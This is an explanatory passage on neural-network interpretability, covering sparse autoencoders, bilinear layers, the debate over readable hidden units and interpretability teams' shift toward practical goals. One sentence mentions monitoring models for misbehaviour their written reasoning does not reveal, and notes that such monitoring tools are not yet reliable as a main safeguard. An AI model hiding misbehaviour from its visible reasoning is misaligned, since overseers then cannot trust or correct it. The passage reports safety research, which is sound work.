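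A Kolmogorov–Arnold network becomes harder to read as it grows. One with 32 features and two hidden layers of 64 units has 6,208 curves. Each can be plotted, but the curves in the second layer act on sums of the first layer's outputs, so none of them shows the effect of a measured feature. The design seems most useful when there are few features and scientists have reason to expect a compact formula.

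### Rewriting hidden activity as a weighted sum

No short formula is likely to describe a language model or an image classifier. Researchers who want to read such a network look for meaningful quantities inside it. A single hidden unit often mixes several quantities, so researchers search for combinations of units rather than individual ones.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller-purpose network that learns such combinations. Let h be the list of values of the hidden units in one layer. The autoencoder approximates it as

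h ≈ b + s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + sₘdₘ

Each d is a fixed direction across the units, and each s is the strength of that direction for the current input. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a LASSO-like penalty on the strengths, so that only a few are nonzero for any one input. Researchers call these components "features", although they are not measured variables, and name each one by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

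In the earlier example of two units with values a + b and a + 2b, the directions are (1, 1) for a and (1, 2) for b. When a = 3 and b = 1, the units' values are (4, 5), which is 3 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, 2). Suppose a unit in the next layer has weights of 2 and −1 on these two units. Direction (1, 1) contributes 3 × (2 − 1) = 3 to its sum, and direction (1, 2) contributes 1 × (2 − 2) = 0. The whole sum therefore comes from a, but we couldn't see this from the weights alone.

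This restores a weighted sum, but only between one layer and the next activation function. The strengths are still nonlinear functions of the original text or pixels. The approximation also leaves an unlabelled error, which contributes to the next layer. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's values with the approximation from the best autoencoders of the time usually made a language model predict as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that it is difficult to convert worse predictions into an equivalent amount of computation accurately. Still, a scientist who reads only the labelled components may miss much of what the model has learned.

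Labels can also be misleading. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of regions tested. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with its own uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives.

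### Layers whose weights multiply out

Another approach is to build networks from layers that are easier to read. A *bilinear* layer applies two sets of weights to the same inputs and multiplies the results, with no activation function. If the two weighted sums for a unit are both x₁ − x₂, the unit computes

(x₁ − x₂)² = x₁² − 2x₁x₂ + x₂²

For features that are 0 or 1, this gives the same outputs as the drug network. The interaction now appears directly as a coefficient of −2, which a scientist can calculate from the weights without running the model on any patients. Doubling one set of weights and halving the other leaves this coefficient unchanged.

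With 32 features, each output of a bilinear layer has 528 coefficients. They form a symmetric table, which standard linear algebra can split into a weighted sum of squares. A few large terms may often be enough to describe it. The description grows quickly with more layers. Two bilinear layers produce products of four features, so each output can have 52,360 coefficients. Many language models use a similar layer that passes one of the two sums through an activation function before multiplying, so its weights can't be multiplied out exactly into coefficients like these.

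### Are the units readable after all?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire challenged the assumption that researchers need to untangle the hidden units first. He had helped to establish that assumption with examples such as an image-recognition unit that responded to both cats and cars. He now believes researchers misread these examples. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he thinks this unit was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share.

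In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata examined each unit's strong positive and strong negative values separately. About 90% of these sets of values had one main role, about 7% had two related roles, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of units interpretable in an older model. He thinks many of the roles that seem unrelated result from gradual growth during training. For example, one unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself".

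If this is right, researchers can study the network itself and avoid the error that an autoencoder adds. But Cammarata says the percentages depend on what counts as one role and on how many weak responses are included. Weak responses may matter. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites Goodfire's finding that removing the weakest 92% of unit activations raises a model's loss by 2.9%. Bushnaq's calculation shows why even a small rise in loss can correspond to a large amount of training.

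Other researchers are divided. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how leading models work internally. Nanda objects that Cammarata uses the word "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). They disagree partly about what it takes to read a network. Knowing that a unit responds to "do it yourself" is like knowing the name of a column in a table. A scientist also needs to know how thousands of such units combine to produce a prediction, and ARC's researchers still can't fully explain how a network with 432 parameters produces its predictions.

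The largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team described its turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey writes that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but that this has proven difficult. The team now favours work likely to improve AI safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring models for misbehaviour that their written reasoning doesn't reveal.

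Partial readings are improving. Only trained researchers could interpret the output of earlier tools, so Anthropic developed a method, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, that turns a model's hidden activity into ordinary text. The method showed a model planning possible rhymes in advance as it wrote a couplet. Lindsey reports that tools of this kind already support monitoring in production but aren't reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

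Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improve the Jacobian lens by grouping similar hidden activity, averaging the slopes within each group, and giving little weight to groups that produce poor readings. The new lens reveals intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, though it still reduces each layer to a single linear map.

### Tables, images, text and sequences

Restricted models and short formulas work best on tables of measured variables, because each column already means something. A pixel in an ordinary photograph has no fixed meaning, since the same cat can appear anywhere in the frame. The position of a word in a text is a poor feature for the same reason. Deep networks build useful quantities from such data, and scientists then have to look for those quantities among the hidden units.

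The type of data is only a rough guide, however. Rudin and Carlson show a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, with one coefficient per pixel. Plotted as an image, the coefficients are negative at the left and right, where a zero has ink and a one usually doesn't. This works because the digits are centred and roughly the same size, so each pixel has a consistent meaning. The RNA strands are sequences, but each position also has a fixed place in the table. In contrast, the features for formation energy form a table of proportions, but they contain so little information about the arrangement of atoms that a simple model can't use them well.

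Neural networks aren't guaranteed to succeed on images and text, either. *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)* (2019) describes a study that treated maps of earthquakes as images with 65,536 pixels each. Mignan notes that the study had far too few maps for so many features.

Looking inside a network helps scientists most when it reveals a quantity they hadn't thought to measure. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* mentions a model for detecting Alzheimer's disease whose inner workings led researchers to a new class of biomarkers. If a laboratory can measure such a biomarker directly, researchers can use it as an ordinary feature in a small regression and test it on new patients.
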